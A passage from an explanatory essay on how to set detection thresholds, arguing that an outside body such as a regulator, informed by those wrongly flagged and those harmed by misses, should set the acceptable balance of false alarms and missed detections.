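Experts don't necessarily weigh errors neutrally. The 1/400 ratio in the tuberculosis example came from a 1971 study that asked how good correct diagnoses are and how bad errors are. The factors it listed included benefits to patients and society, but also the physician's self-esteem, reputation and professional fee. A company that sets its own weights may likewise give too much weight to lost customers and too little to harm to people who aren't its customers.

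One alternative is to publish the probability and let each user choose a threshold. This works well for an inbox, where the same person suffers from both the spam and the lost mail, but badly when false alarms and missed detections harm different people. Someone who wants help making a weapon would choose a very lenient filter, and a person who receives threats can't protect themselves by adjusting the sender's settings.

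For those cases, it makes more sense for a body outside the company, such as a regulator or an independent board, to set an acceptable range for how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms. It would first hear from people likely to be wrongly flagged and people likely to be harmed by misses. Engineers would then choose the threshold, since they know the detector's error rates, and adjust it when the base rate or the model changes. The outside body would still have to make difficult guesses, especially about rare catastrophes, but it could publish its reasons and revise the range as evidence about both kinds of error accumulates.
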